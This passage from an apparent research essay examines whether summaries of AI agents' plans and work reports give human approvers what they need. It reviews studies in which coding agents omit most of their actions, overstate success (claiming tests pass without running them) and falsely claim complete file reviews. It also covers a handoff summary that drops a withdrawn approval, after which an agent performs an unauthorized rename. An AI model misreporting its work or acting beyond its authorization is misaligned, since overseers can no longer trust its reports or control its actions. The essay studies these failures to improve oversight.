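omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of this result follows from how short the reports are relative to the logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover at most 6.8% of a 59-action log. An agent that truthfully wrote "I updated all 12 configuration files" would get credit for one edit and appear to have omitted the other 11.

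Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave another model only the report and had it list the actions that the report implied. They compared this list with the log by counting the actions of each type. The average score was 0.202 out of 1, so the model could rebuild about a fifth of the log. The score, known as F1, falls when the list contains wrong actions and when it lacks real ones:

F1 = 2 × (matching actions) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

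If the model listed four actions and all matched, it would still score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions. Readers would learn little about risk even from a perfect match, because running a test and running a command that deletes a database count as the same type of action.

Reports were about equally sparse whether or not the work had gone well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, so a reader can't use a report's sparseness to pick out the sessions that need a closer look.

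### When the work leaves the plan

The same study measured how far agents departed from what they had planned:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (number of steps in the plan)

LCS (longest common subsequence) is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with or without other actions in between. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. It averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions that had a usable plan and a log, and agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code when it had left the plan, so by that standard leaving the plan wasn't a sign of bad work.

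Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then tested whether the report resembled the plan or the log more closely. They call their index "repair":

repair = LCS(report, plan) / (claims in the report) − LCS(report, log) / (claims in the report)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, but reports completing all three planned actions. All three reported actions match the plan, but only two match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

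The median index was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the index tended to rise as agents diverged further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), meaning that their reports shifted towards the plan.

Part of that pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any series of actions that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index cannot be above zero. When an agent abandons its plan, the definitions allow the index to be positive but do not require it, and it usually was positive in the sessions with the greatest divergence. In those sessions, a principal who had approved the plan would read a report that seemed to confirm what they remembered approving, even though the agent had done something else.

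The researchers also tried to count false claims by using a language model to check whether the log supported each one, but this part of the method failed. When they checked 99 of the claims by hand, their labels matched the model's only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model labelled 37 claims as supported that the human coder labelled as unsupported, and the reverse happened with only 7. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

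Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that the logs did not support 35.3% of claims. Their omission figure is safer to rely on, because a lenient checker would undercount omissions.

### Overstated success

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a more reliable estimate of false claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, because researchers read the reports themselves. They sampled 435 work reports from the same SWE-chat collection. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or were not enough to establish it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

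Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the proposal the user wanted to update had not changed. Another agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings, although the interface still requested only 100.

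Both agents had done real work, and a glance at the tests or the changed setting would have seemed to support the report. The users noticed the errors because the outcome was visibly wrong. This collection is limited because it can contain only errors that somebody noticed. The 37% figure comes from a random sample of sessions, so it doesn't have this weakness.

Correcting a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. In these cases the user could still ask the agent for more work, but that would not help once the hospital's backups were gone.

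### Files that nobody opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tasks that required reviewing every file in a set. In one, the agent audited a billing service's code for security problems. In another, it turned a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief. Each set of files fitted within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of space.

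A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by that lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't disclose the unread files in another 27.5%.

The models differed in how they misled the reader. When its review was incomplete, Grok 4.6 did not mention the gap 66% of the time and claimed full coverage 10% of the time. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest. Comparing each claim with the log would expose most of the misleading reports from Claude Opus 5 but few of those from Grok 4.6.

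In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to hand parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings. This resembles a summary tree, since the main agent relies partly on other agents' accounts of the files. Delegation led to more complete reading, but when a review remained incomplete, the report omitted this fact in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

Each task also contained between one and four planted defects that a good review should report. The researchers therefore knew in advance which facts mattered, so their experiment comes close to measuring decision-relevant omissions. When all the evidence for a defect had reached the agent, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time and left it out about one time in six. Agents may have failed to recognize some of the omitted defects and thought others too minor to mention, but a person relying on the report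 would miss them in either case.

The share of missed defects varied with how much the agent had read and what it reported about its coverage.

| Coverage of the files | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read at least one line of every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 76.8% |

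Agents missed almost a third of the defects even when they had opened every file, partly because they hadn't always read far enough. The reports that disclosed an incomplete review missed the most defects, but many of them came from a task on mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to find. Their readers would at least know to ask for the rest of the review.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and defects that required connecting information across several files, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the problem. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

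### Approvals that someone had withdrawn

The compaction experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that a summary can lose a user's restriction. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested whether summaries also add permissions and restrictions that never existed. Chu gave agents artificial record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Partway through, the agent wrote a handoff summary, and a new instance continued the task from that summary alone.

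In one set of 2,138 summaries, 1.2% of those by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b stated a restriction that the ledger did not support. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. Two AI readers made these judgements but read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. Both models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Some of the false permissions resulted from omissions. In one task, a fictional approver named Ben Mehta approved a rename and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but left out the withdrawal. Chu restarted the next instance from that summary four times, and it carried out the rename in two of those runs. It never did so when neutral filler replaced the sentence about the approval.

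The same edit reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 across two sets of runs. Chu decided to combine those sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48. For invented restrictions, a test that Chu had specified in advance found no significant effect on the next instance's behaviour.

A false permission in a plan summary could do similar damage. Suppose the hospital's data protection officer approved the early deletion of the backups in one document and withdrew the approval in another. If the summary mentioned only the approval, the director would conclude that a specialist had already considered the question and would have less reason to look into it herself.

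### What carries over to plans

A summary can omit many actions and still include the details that matter to a decision. An 80-word summary that mentioned only ten of the hospital's steps could include both conflicting deadlines, while one ten times as long could leave both out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's figure of 9.4% does not measure this difference.

The planted defects and the medical harm scores are better guides, but they measure different things. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the source always contained a serious problem, and agents omitted about one in six of the problems whose evidence they had seen. The study by Williams and colleagues used ordinary emergency notes, and many may have contained no facts that could cause permanent harm if omitted. The two serious omissions in 100 summaries therefore reflect both how often such facts occur and how often the model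 omits them.

A principal needs to know how likely a summary is to leave out a serious problem if the plan contains one. The one-in-six figure is a closer measure of this, but it may be too optimistic for a very short summary, because the agents in that experiment were looking for defects and didn't have to fit their findings into 80 words.

Some of the evidence about reports does not apply to plans, because an agent that hasn't started the work cannot claim that its tests passed. But plans often rest on preparation that the agent says it has finished. If the hospital's agent wrote that it had checked every connection between the old system and the laboratories, that sentence would be a report, and the director would have the same reasons to doubt it. In the planning-brief task, for example, the agent had to propose future work from a set of files, and this was one of the two tasks in which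 agents read the smallest share of the text.

The findings from medicine and science apply more directly to plans, because there too the model starts from a finished text and selects what to keep. The main difference is that an emergency note covers one patient in about 800 words, while the hospital's plan is about 50 times as long. Omission rates for single facts could also understate the problem when facts matter only in combination, as the hospital's two deadlines do.

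Agents never carried out 27.7% of planned steps, which suggests how far their work could depart from even a perfectly summarized plan. This is only a rough guide, because many of the plans were passing remarks such as "let me check the tests", and the researchers did not separate out plans that a user had formally approved.

None of these studies measured what a principal learns from a plan's summary before approving the plan. To measure this, researchers could adapt the planted-defect method by putting conflicts like the hospital's two dates into otherwise sound plans, having a model summarize the plans at several lengths, and counting how often both facts appear in the top-level summary. Smyth and colleagues took two precautions worth copying. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it no longer reported the defect once they had removed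 it. With those checks, it would be hard to blame an unfair test for a conflict missing from the summary.

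## Why the details that matter cannot all be named in advance

No summarizer can completely follow an instruction to include everything that matters to the decision, though giving that instruction would be the simplest remedy for omissions. Decision theory gives "matters" an exact meaning, so we can calculate what a missing detail would have been worth. But the answer depends on what the reader already knows and wants, and a detail that is worth nothing alone can be worth a lot together with another.

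### What a detail is worth

Suppose a reviewer has read a summary S but not a certain detail D of the plan. The value of the detail is how much learning it would improve the result she can expect from her decision:

value of D given S = E_D[max_a E(U(a) | S, D)] − max_a E(U(a) | S)

Here *a* is an action open to the reviewer, such as approving or rejecting the plan, and U(a) is its utility, a number for how good the result would be by her own standards. E(U(a) | S) is the utility she expects on average after reading the summary, and max_a means she picks the action with the highest average. The last term is the best she can do with the summary alone.

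In the first term she also knows D when she chooses. Before she learns D, its value is uncertain, so E_D averages over the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is given the summary.

Suppose a plan is worth 100 if it is sound and −3,000 if it contains a harmful step, and rejecting it is worth 0. After reading the summary, the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the plan contains a harmful step.

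- Approving without the detail: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−3,000) = 38
- Deciding with the detail: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98

She would approve the plan without the detail, because 38 is better than 0. Seeing the detail would let her reject the plan if it were harmful and still approve it if it were sound. The detail is therefore worth 60, even though it would leave her decision unchanged 98 times out of 100.

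A detail has value only if it could change the decision. If approving is the best action whatever D turns out to be, the reviewer approves with or without knowing D, her average result is the same, and the two terms cancel. If reading takes no time or effort, the value can't be negative, since she could ignore what she learned. And if she can't reject or amend the plan, only one action is left, so every detail of the plan is worth nothing to her.

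Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out this approach in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact. The most a person should pay the clairvoyant is also an upper limit on what any real investigation of that fact is worth.

Howard objected to measuring information by probability alone. By that measure, if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper were equally likely, news of either would carry the same amount of information. A summarizer that kept the most surprising details of a plan would make a similar mistake.

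The formula above measures value as an increase in expected utility. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* also describes measuring it as the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the information, and advises against the utility measure in some settings where attitudes to risk matter. The difference doesn't affect the examples here, which add up gains and losses.

### Two dates that matter only together

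The harm in the hospital's plan comes from two facts in combination. Suppose the director reads a summary that omits both the date for deleting the backups and the deadline for reconciling the records. From experience, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the deletion is early and a 10% chance that the reconciliation is late, and she treats the two as independent.

| Backup deletion | Reconciliation | Probability | Value if approved |
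|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Early | 81% | 100 |
| Early | Early | 9% | 100 |
| Late | Late | 9% | 100 |
| Early | Late | 1% | −800 |

In this simplified example, she can only approve the plan or reject it, and rejecting it has a value of 0. If she approves it without checking the details, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−800) = 91.

If she learns that the deletion is early but still doesn't know about the reconciliation, the chance of a conflict rises from 1% to 10%, and approving is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−800) = 10. That is still better than 0, so she approves. If she learns that the deletion is late, there can be no conflict, and she also approves. Learning only the deletion date is therefore worth 0, because it never changes her decision. The same is true of learning only the reconciliation deadline.

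If she learns both facts, she can reject the plan in the one case out of a hundred where they conflict. Her expected result is then 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the two facts together are worth 8.

A summarizer that scored details one at a time would give each of these facts a zero and drop both in favour of any detail that scored higher. A summarizer that had read the plan, which shows that the deletion was early, would also drop both if it judged each fact by whether telling the director that fact alone would change her mind.

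The scores are exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 800, learning of an early deletion would be just enough to make the director reject the plan. Each fact would then be worth 1 alone, and the two together would be worth 10. Scoring them separately would still greatly understate their importance.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes this pattern with an example about the weather. The temperature or the dew point alone may be of little use for predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together. Facts like these are complements. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are closer to substitutes, because someone who already has one gains less from the other.

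Howard's own example, in the paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted, is a milder case of the effect. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Learning its costs would raise its expected profit by 1/96 of a unit, and learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, even though the costs and the rival bid are independent.

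A summarizer could look for such combinations, but the hospital's plan has 130,816 pairs of steps and more than 22 million groups of three. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied the related problem of deciding which sensors to read or which medical tests to run. A common shortcut is to pick the most useful observation, then the one that adds most to it, and so on, but in general this doesn't guarantee a good result.

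Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for finding the best selection when the unknowns form a chain, with each one directly linked only to its neighbours. One sensor's temperature readings over a day can form such a chain, but a plan in which step 93 is directly linked to step 418 does not. For networks somewhat more complicated than chains, they proved that finding the best selection belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP-complete problems.

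These results cover the worst case, and a capable model may not need to try every combination. It could identify the backups as the only remaining copy of the original records, then check for every step that relies on them. That would find the hospital's conflict quickly, but only because the model started with a good guess about what to look for.

The value of a detail also depends on which actions the reviewer has thought of. Suppose the director could require the IT department to keep the backups until the data team has finished, which would make the plan worth 95 whatever the dates are. If she knew neither date, she would choose this option, because 95 is better than 91. Learning the deletion date alone would now be worth 4.5, since in nine cases out of ten she could safely drop the precaution and gain 5. Learning both dates would be worth 4.95. The extra option turns the two facts from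 complements into near-substitutes, and a summarizer usually can't tell whether the reviewer has thought of it.

### A summary that is enough for one decision

If the value of a detail depends so much on the decision, could any summary be good enough for every decision? The statistician David Blackwell studied a general form of this question in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where "experiment" means any source of information about an unknown state of the world. Under a definition he took from earlier work, one experiment is more informative than another if people who have the first can do at least as well in every possible decision as people who have the second.

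Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second source by processing the first, possibly with random choices but without any further information about the world. A plan and its summary meet this condition because the summarizer makes the summary from the plan. An ideal reader, who reads instantly and draws every correct inference, could write the same summary herself, so the summary can never be better for her than the plan.

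The converse is also true. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for cases with two possible states of the world, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof, extending results by two other mathematicians. So a summary can be as useful as the plan for every decision only if a reader could use it to reconstruct something just as informative about the world as the plan. Almost any summary short enough to be useful will not meet this condition.

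For a single decision, though, a very short summary can be as good as the plan. In the hospital example, "The dates do not conflict" covers the first three rows of the table, and "The dates conflict" covers the fourth. Either sentence is enough for the director to choose correctly between approving and rejecting, so she can expect 99, the same as if she knew both dates.

Suppose she must also decide whether to keep paying for backup storage until the end of the month, which depends on whether the IT department deletes the backups early. If she knows from the summary only that the dates do not conflict, there is still a 1-in-11 chance of an early deletion. She would need the plan itself to find out, even though the summary had everything she needed for her first decision.

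Two summaries of the same plan often can't be ranked until someone specifies the decision they will be used for. One that lists costs may be better for approving the budget, while one that lists access rights is better for judging security.

Blackwell's result assumes that the summarizer adds no information. But a language model might add that the copying software named in step 200 has a history of corrupting dates, which the plan doesn't mention. The summary could then help even an ideal reader who didn't already know this.

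### When a summary beats the full text

The ideal reader also loses nothing by reading, but the hospital's director would need about 205 minutes to read the whole plan. If each minute subtracts 0.05 on the scale used above, reading it all would subtract about 10.2, which is more than the 8 she would gain from finding the conflict. She would end up with about 88.8, less than the expected 91 from approving the plan without reading it. A summary containing both dates would take her 24 seconds to read and leave her with almost the full 99.

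Krause and Guestrin make the same point about medical tests, which can cost more than any result could be worth. Higher stakes can justify the cost. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 3,000, the missing detail was worth 60, so at the same cost per minute it would be worth reading the entire plan to find it.

Reading the full plan takes time and may also overwhelm the reader. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, originally considered giving some participants the full text of ten restaurant reviews, averaging about 1,600 tokens for all ten, but dropped the idea because people in their pilot studies found it overwhelming. The hospital's plan would be about 30 times as long. A tired reader may also read past both dates without connecting them, in which case she has spent time on the plan and gained nothing.

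This justifies using summaries, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to put in them. The calculation also assumes that the director can estimate the probability of a conflict she has not yet found. If it has never occurred to her that the IT department might delete the backups before the data team finishes, she has no reason to set aside time to check for that.

### Readers who know and want different things

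The formula includes the reviewer's knowledge, because her expectations depend on what she already believes as well as on the summary. Suppose one director learned at a meeting last week that the reconciliation would finish late. For her, approving the plan without knowing the deletion date is worth only 10. Learning the date would let her reject the plan in the one case out of ten where it is early, which raises her expected result to 90. The date is therefore worth 80 to her, although it was worth 0 to a director who didn't know about the delay. The summarizer would have to know about the meeting to know that the date matters to her.

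How much a detail matters depends just as much on the reviewer's values. In the example with a 2% chance of harm, the detail is worth 60 to a reviewer who counts the harm as a loss of 3,000, but only 1 to one who counts it as a loss of 50. A reviewer who counts it as a loss of 6,000 would reject the plan without the detail, since approving blind has an expected value of −22. The detail is worth 98 to her because it lets her approve the plan when it is sound.

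*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when a summary is designed for the wrong kind of reader. Each summary showed people what a simple AI agent did in a few situations, and they then had to predict what it would do in new ones.

Lage and colleagues made two kinds of summary. One was for readers who expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar example. The other was for readers who infer the agent's goal and use it to predict what the agent will do. In computer simulations, summaries usually worked best when they matched the simulated reader's method.

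The researchers then recruited 147 people online. In one task, the agent chose among four treatments in a simulation of HIV, with the medical names disguised. People who saw the summary designed for comparing examples predicted 45% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw the summary designed for inferring goals and 25% for guessing. When asked how they had made their predictions, 78% described looking for similar examples, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. Every example in both summaries was accurate, but the goal-based summary suited almost none of its readers.

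In the second task, an agent moved around a grid of coloured squares, and the two summaries did about equally well, at 38% and 37%. Participants differed more from each other here. About 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described comparing examples, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who compared examples. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it went only by colour.

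This early study predates the common use of language models as summarizers, and predicting a simple agent's next move is much easier to score than approving a plan. Still, people doing the same grid task reasoned in different ways, which is a reason not to design one summary for a typical reader. Lage and colleagues suggested involving the reader in building the summary. A current model could also ask reviewers what they know and care about before writing.

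Asking helps only with things the reviewer can already put into words. In the formula, U(a) is fixed before she starts reading, but people who judge AI output sometimes revise their criteria as they go. If someone asked the director what she wanted to know about the move, she might not think to mention who answers the clinics' telephones. But if she reads in the full plan that the phone lines will be closed for one night, she may realize that she would not accept this.

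Important details are harder to name in advance for new kinds of plan. A hospital that has moved its records several times has some idea of what went wrong before, and a summarizer can learn from those cases. If an AI agent proposes a method that nobody has used, there may be no record of which details mattered. Even within a single plan, a later step can show why an earlier one matters, as in the mystery novels that Wu and colleagues discuss.

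### Choosing text by its effect on a decision

When there are enough past cases, researchers can use them to learn what matters. Hsu and Tan call their approach decision-focused summarization, and their motivating example is a doctor judging a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer. An ordinary summary of the medical notes might include an irrelevant knee injury and treat the patient's smoking as a minor point. A model that has learned from past cases could identify the smoking as relevant, even if the notes never connect it with the pancreas.

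Hsu and Tan tested the idea on restaurant reviews from the website Yelp. The task was to use a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its average rating after 50. They first trained a model to make this prediction from the full text of the ten reviews, with data on 18,112 restaurants split between training and testing. A second program then built a summary by selecting sentences from the reviews. Its main aim was to make this gap as small as possible:

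gap = |f(summary) − f(full text)|

Here *f* is the rating the model predicts from a text. The program also favoured sentences that reflected the full range of opinions in the reviews and did not repeat each other. In one example, a standard summarizer picked only favourable sentences about a pancake restaurant, while this method included an unfavourable one.

Hsu and Tan tested the summaries on pairs of restaurants that had the same average rating after ten reviews but differed by at least one star after 50. The model had to pick the one that would do better. It was right 76.0% of the time with the full reviews, 76.1% with the new summaries of about 50 tokens, and 64.4% with the best of the ordinary summaries. Blackwell's theory allows a short text to do as well as a long one for a particular decision, and this result is close to a practical case of that.

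The method worked much less well for people, who picked the better restaurant 54.7% of the time after reading the same summaries. Of the summaries Hsu and Tan tried with people, only these produced results statistically distinguishable from guessing, and the improvement was small. The program had chosen sentences for their effect on the model, and those sentences apparently did much less to inform a human reader. Lage and colleagues had found a similar problem two years earlier with summaries built for a reader who reasoned differently from the actual one.

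The method also needs thousands of past cases of the same decision with known results, and no hospital has moved its records that many times. A current language model could act as the reviewer without such training, and a program could then keep the details that changed the model's verdict. But the summary would again be designed for the model's judgement, not necessarily the director's.

The program can also miss important details because of how it searches. It adds sentences one at a time and keeps only a few of the best partial summaries at each step. If neither of the hospital's dates changed the predicted decision by itself, the program might drop both before trying them together.

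### How much is predictable after all

Still, anyone with experience could list many of the most serious kinds of facts about a plan in advance, such as permanent deletions, large payments, and new access to private data. An emergency physician could probably have listed stroke alerts and eye-pressure readings before seeing any notes. Those were the two most harmful omissions that Williams and colleagues found.

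Differences in values also matter less when the stakes are high. Reviewers may disagree about whether a harmful step counts as a loss of 500 or 5,000, but all of them will reject the plan once they know for certain that it contains the step. They may still disagree about how much effort to put into looking for such a step, but that matters less for a summarizer that has already read it. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about minor inconveniences.

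Even the hospital's two dates are easier to deal with than the calculation suggests. If permanent deletions always had to be disclosed, the director would learn about day 7 even if nobody had predicted the conflict. Once she knows the deletion is early, learning the reconciliation deadline is worth 80 to her. If she realizes the backups are the last copy of the original records, she has a good reason to ask what still depends on them. A rule may therefore need to reveal only one of two details that are dangerous in combination, as long as the reader is alert enough to ask about the other.

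Experienced reviewers agree on a good deal, but not everything. In the study by Lin and colleagues, both clinicians confirmed only about half of the omissions that at least one considered meaningful. Facts that both clinicians want are the best candidates for a general list. The other half may include facts that only one clinician would use and facts that one clinician misjudged.

Important facts are harder to name in advance when they look routine to the people who know most about them, as the change in testing did to TSB's IT function. A request to report every major risk might not have brought that change to the board. A request to report every change to the agreed testing would have, but someone would have had to think of asking for that beforehand.

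## Rules that force certain facts into the summary

Mandatory disclosure rules specify in advance which facts a summary must include. For an AI agent's plan, a sensible list would include irreversible acts, spending, new permissions, effects on third parties and departures from the principal's instructions.

| Kind of fact | Possible case in the hospital's plan | What the reviewer needs to know |
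|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act | The IT department deletes the backups | The date, and whether another copy exists |
| Spending | Wards pay overtime during the move | The total for the whole plan |
| New permission | A contractor can open patient records | Which records, and until when |
| Effect on third parties | The clinics' phone lines close for a night | Who loses the service, and for how long |
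| Departure from instructions | Staff rehearse with a sample of the records instead of all of them | The original instruction and the change |

Whether a step deletes something that nobody can restore is a question of fact, unlike the step's importance, which depends on the reader. A summarizer may have to look at other steps to answer it.

The disclosures also need to bypass the summary tree. A program can check every leaf for the listed kinds of fact and copy each match unchanged to the top. If the program recognizes a deletion 95% of the time, the deletion has a 95% chance of reaching the director, because it skips the three rounds of summarizing. Wang and colleagues preserved users' instructions the same way.

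These rules make the summary longer. If one step in 20 needed a 15-word disclosure, the hospital's director would have about 390 extra words to read, and her reading time would rise from 24 seconds to two minutes. Setting a minimum size for disclosure would shorten the summary, but with a £10,000 threshold, an agent could make 40 payments of £9,000 without having to disclose any of them. Rules about spending should therefore apply to totals as well as single payments.

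*Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) describes an early design of this kind. Its assistant, Verdi, handles requests such as loan applications by combining small programs called skills. Verdi's developers list the information that counts as sensitive, such as income and credit scores. Any skill that takes a listed item as input can run only after the user has authorized it, so the planning software can't produce a valid plan without that step.

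Sreedharan and colleagues considered asking users about each item of data separately, but chose to ask once per skill to reduce interruptions. The drawback is that a user who lets the loan skill have their account number may not be asked again when the same skill later receives their credit score.

### Summaries computed from a formal plan

A program that searches ordinary prose for disclosures can miss some. If the plan is written in a formal language, software can calculate the plan's effects instead.

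Planning researchers often arrange a plan as a hierarchy. The lowest level consists of primitive actions, which the agent can carry out directly. Each has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it starts, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. The higher levels consist of abstract tasks, such as "close the old system", which the agent refines into smaller tasks. In the standard version of this approach, abstract tasks have no preconditions or effects of their own, as *ChatHTN* (2025) explains. The name of an abstract task therefore does not guarantee what the task will change.

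Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, showed how software can work out this missing information from the lower-level actions. For each abstract task, the software lists the conditions that apply before, during and after it. A "must" condition holds in every successful way of carrying out the task, while a "may" condition holds in at least one. Another label gives rough timing, such as whether a condition holds throughout the task or only for part of it.

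In one example, a factory manager has to make a part called H. Either of two machines, M1 and M2, can combine parts A and B into an intermediate part, G, but only M2 can turn G into H. The summary of the whole job lists part A as something that must be available at the start, and M1 as something that may have to be, because the manager could use M2 for both stages.

The summary also lists M2 as a "may" precondition, although the job always needs it. The software uses only the summaries of the two stages, which suggest that the first stage might free M2 for the second. But the first stage releases M2 only if it needed the machine to begin with. Clement and colleagues accept this imprecision because an exact answer could take as much computing as solving the whole planning problem. A reviewer who reads "may" as "probably won't" could therefore overlook a condition that the job always needs.

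### How effects move up the hierarchy

De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, extended the method to plans with variables, so that software can summarize "travel to Y" once and reuse the result for any destination. They distinguish between must effects, which are true at the end of every successful execution, and "mentioned" effects, which appear somewhere among the possible actions. If a task offers a choice between two options, its summary combines theirs as follows:

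must(task) = must(option 1) ∩ must(option 2)

mentioned(task) = mentioned(option 1) ∪ mentioned(option 2)

The first line keeps only the effects that both options guarantee, while the second keeps every effect listed for either option. When a task has several ordered steps, the software also checks whether a later step could undo an earlier effect.

One of their examples is a Mars rover that travels to a location Y, tests the soil and sends the results to its lander. It can send them over a connection or, if the lander is out of range, drive to the lander and upload them there. The software works upwards:

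1. Both ways of sending end with the results transmitted, so this is a must effect of "send the results".
2. Only one of them takes the rover to the lander, so being at the lander is just a mentioned effect.
3. Travelling to Y guarantees that the rover is at Y, but sending the results might move it away again. For the whole trip, being at Y therefore drops from a must effect to a mentioned one.
4. Nothing undoes the transmission, so it remains a must effect at the top.

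Someone who reads only the top summary can rely on the results arriving but not on where the rover will be afterwards.

The mentioned list can include things that will never happen. De Silva and colleagues give the example of a plan to go to work, have drinks and travel home. One way home is to drive, which uses fuel but requires being sober. The drinks rule out driving, but "fuel used" stays on the list because the software doesn't deduce this. For a reviewer, this is a safer mistake than leaving out an effect that could occur.

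A more worrying limit is that their method drops effects that a later step is certain to undo. The rover picks up a soil sample and puts it down again, so the summary of that task doesn't mention holding a sample. If the hospital closed the clinics' phone lines and reopened them in the morning, a list of final effects would leave out the closure. A contractor's temporary access to patient records could also be left out. The lists by Clement and colleagues can keep such facts because they include conditions that hold during a task. A disclosure rule needs to cover these conditions as well as the final effects.

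### Finding the conflict over the backups

Suppose the hospital's formal plan records that step 93 needs the backups until day 30 and that step 418 deletes them on day 7. The software then passes both facts up the tree.

| Level | Data-quality work | Closing the old equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Original steps | Step 93 must have the backups throughout | Step 418 must end with no backups |
| First summaries | Steps 89–96 must have the backups at some point | Steps 417–424 must delete the backups at some point |
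| Second summaries | Steps 65–128 must have the backups at some point | Steps 385–448 must delete the backups at some point |

This method includes both facts without scoring them or weighing them against others for space, whereas the earlier value calculation gave each date a score of zero by itself.

Where the two branches meet at the top of the plan, the software finds that one branch needs the backups that the other deletes. Clement and colleagues call this a threat. Each summary also contains a flag that is true only if the task would succeed no matter how the agent refined and timed it. The threat makes the flag false for the hospital's whole plan.

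The flag doesn't prove that the plan will fail, because "at some point" leaves out the dates. To find them, the software needs to expand only the two branches involved. It would read 40 passages: 8 second-level summaries, then 16 first-level summaries, and finally 16 original steps. The original steps would show that the deletion comes 23 days before the end of the reconciliation, so the conflict is certain unless someone changes a date. The software must process all 512 steps once to calculate the lists, but it doesn't have to compare all 130,816 pairs of steps.

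The director could also remove the threat without expanding anything, by making the whole closure of the old equipment wait until the data-quality work had finished. The order of the steps inside each branch would then no longer matter. This would be safe but probably wasteful, since the hospital would keep old servers running for weeks when it needed only the backups.

Clement and colleagues measured this trade-off in their factory example, where three managers had to share machines and transport. A schedule in which the managers carried out their plans one after another took 1.9 seconds to compute and lasted 210 time units. Looking one level deeper took 69 seconds and shortened the schedule to 180 units. A still more detailed solution took 667 seconds and shortened it to 170.

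Their method can also summarize resource use. In another example, a rover can take one of three paths, and its highest power use is between 4 and 6 watts, depending on the path. The trip is impossible with 3 watts available, possible on some paths with 4, and possible on any path with 6. Clement and colleagues note that the same calculation works for durations and for amounts that add up. For the hospital, the method would report the 80 hours of nursing time taken from the wards, a total that the plan doesn't include.

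### Landmarks and causal links

Software can also use a formal plan's goal to choose what goes in the summary. A landmark is a fact that every successful plan must make true on the way to the goal. When a user asks the assistant Verdi what it did, it lists the landmarks instead of every step. For a loan application, these could include finding out the applicant's income and credit score. The user can then ask how Verdi obtained each one.

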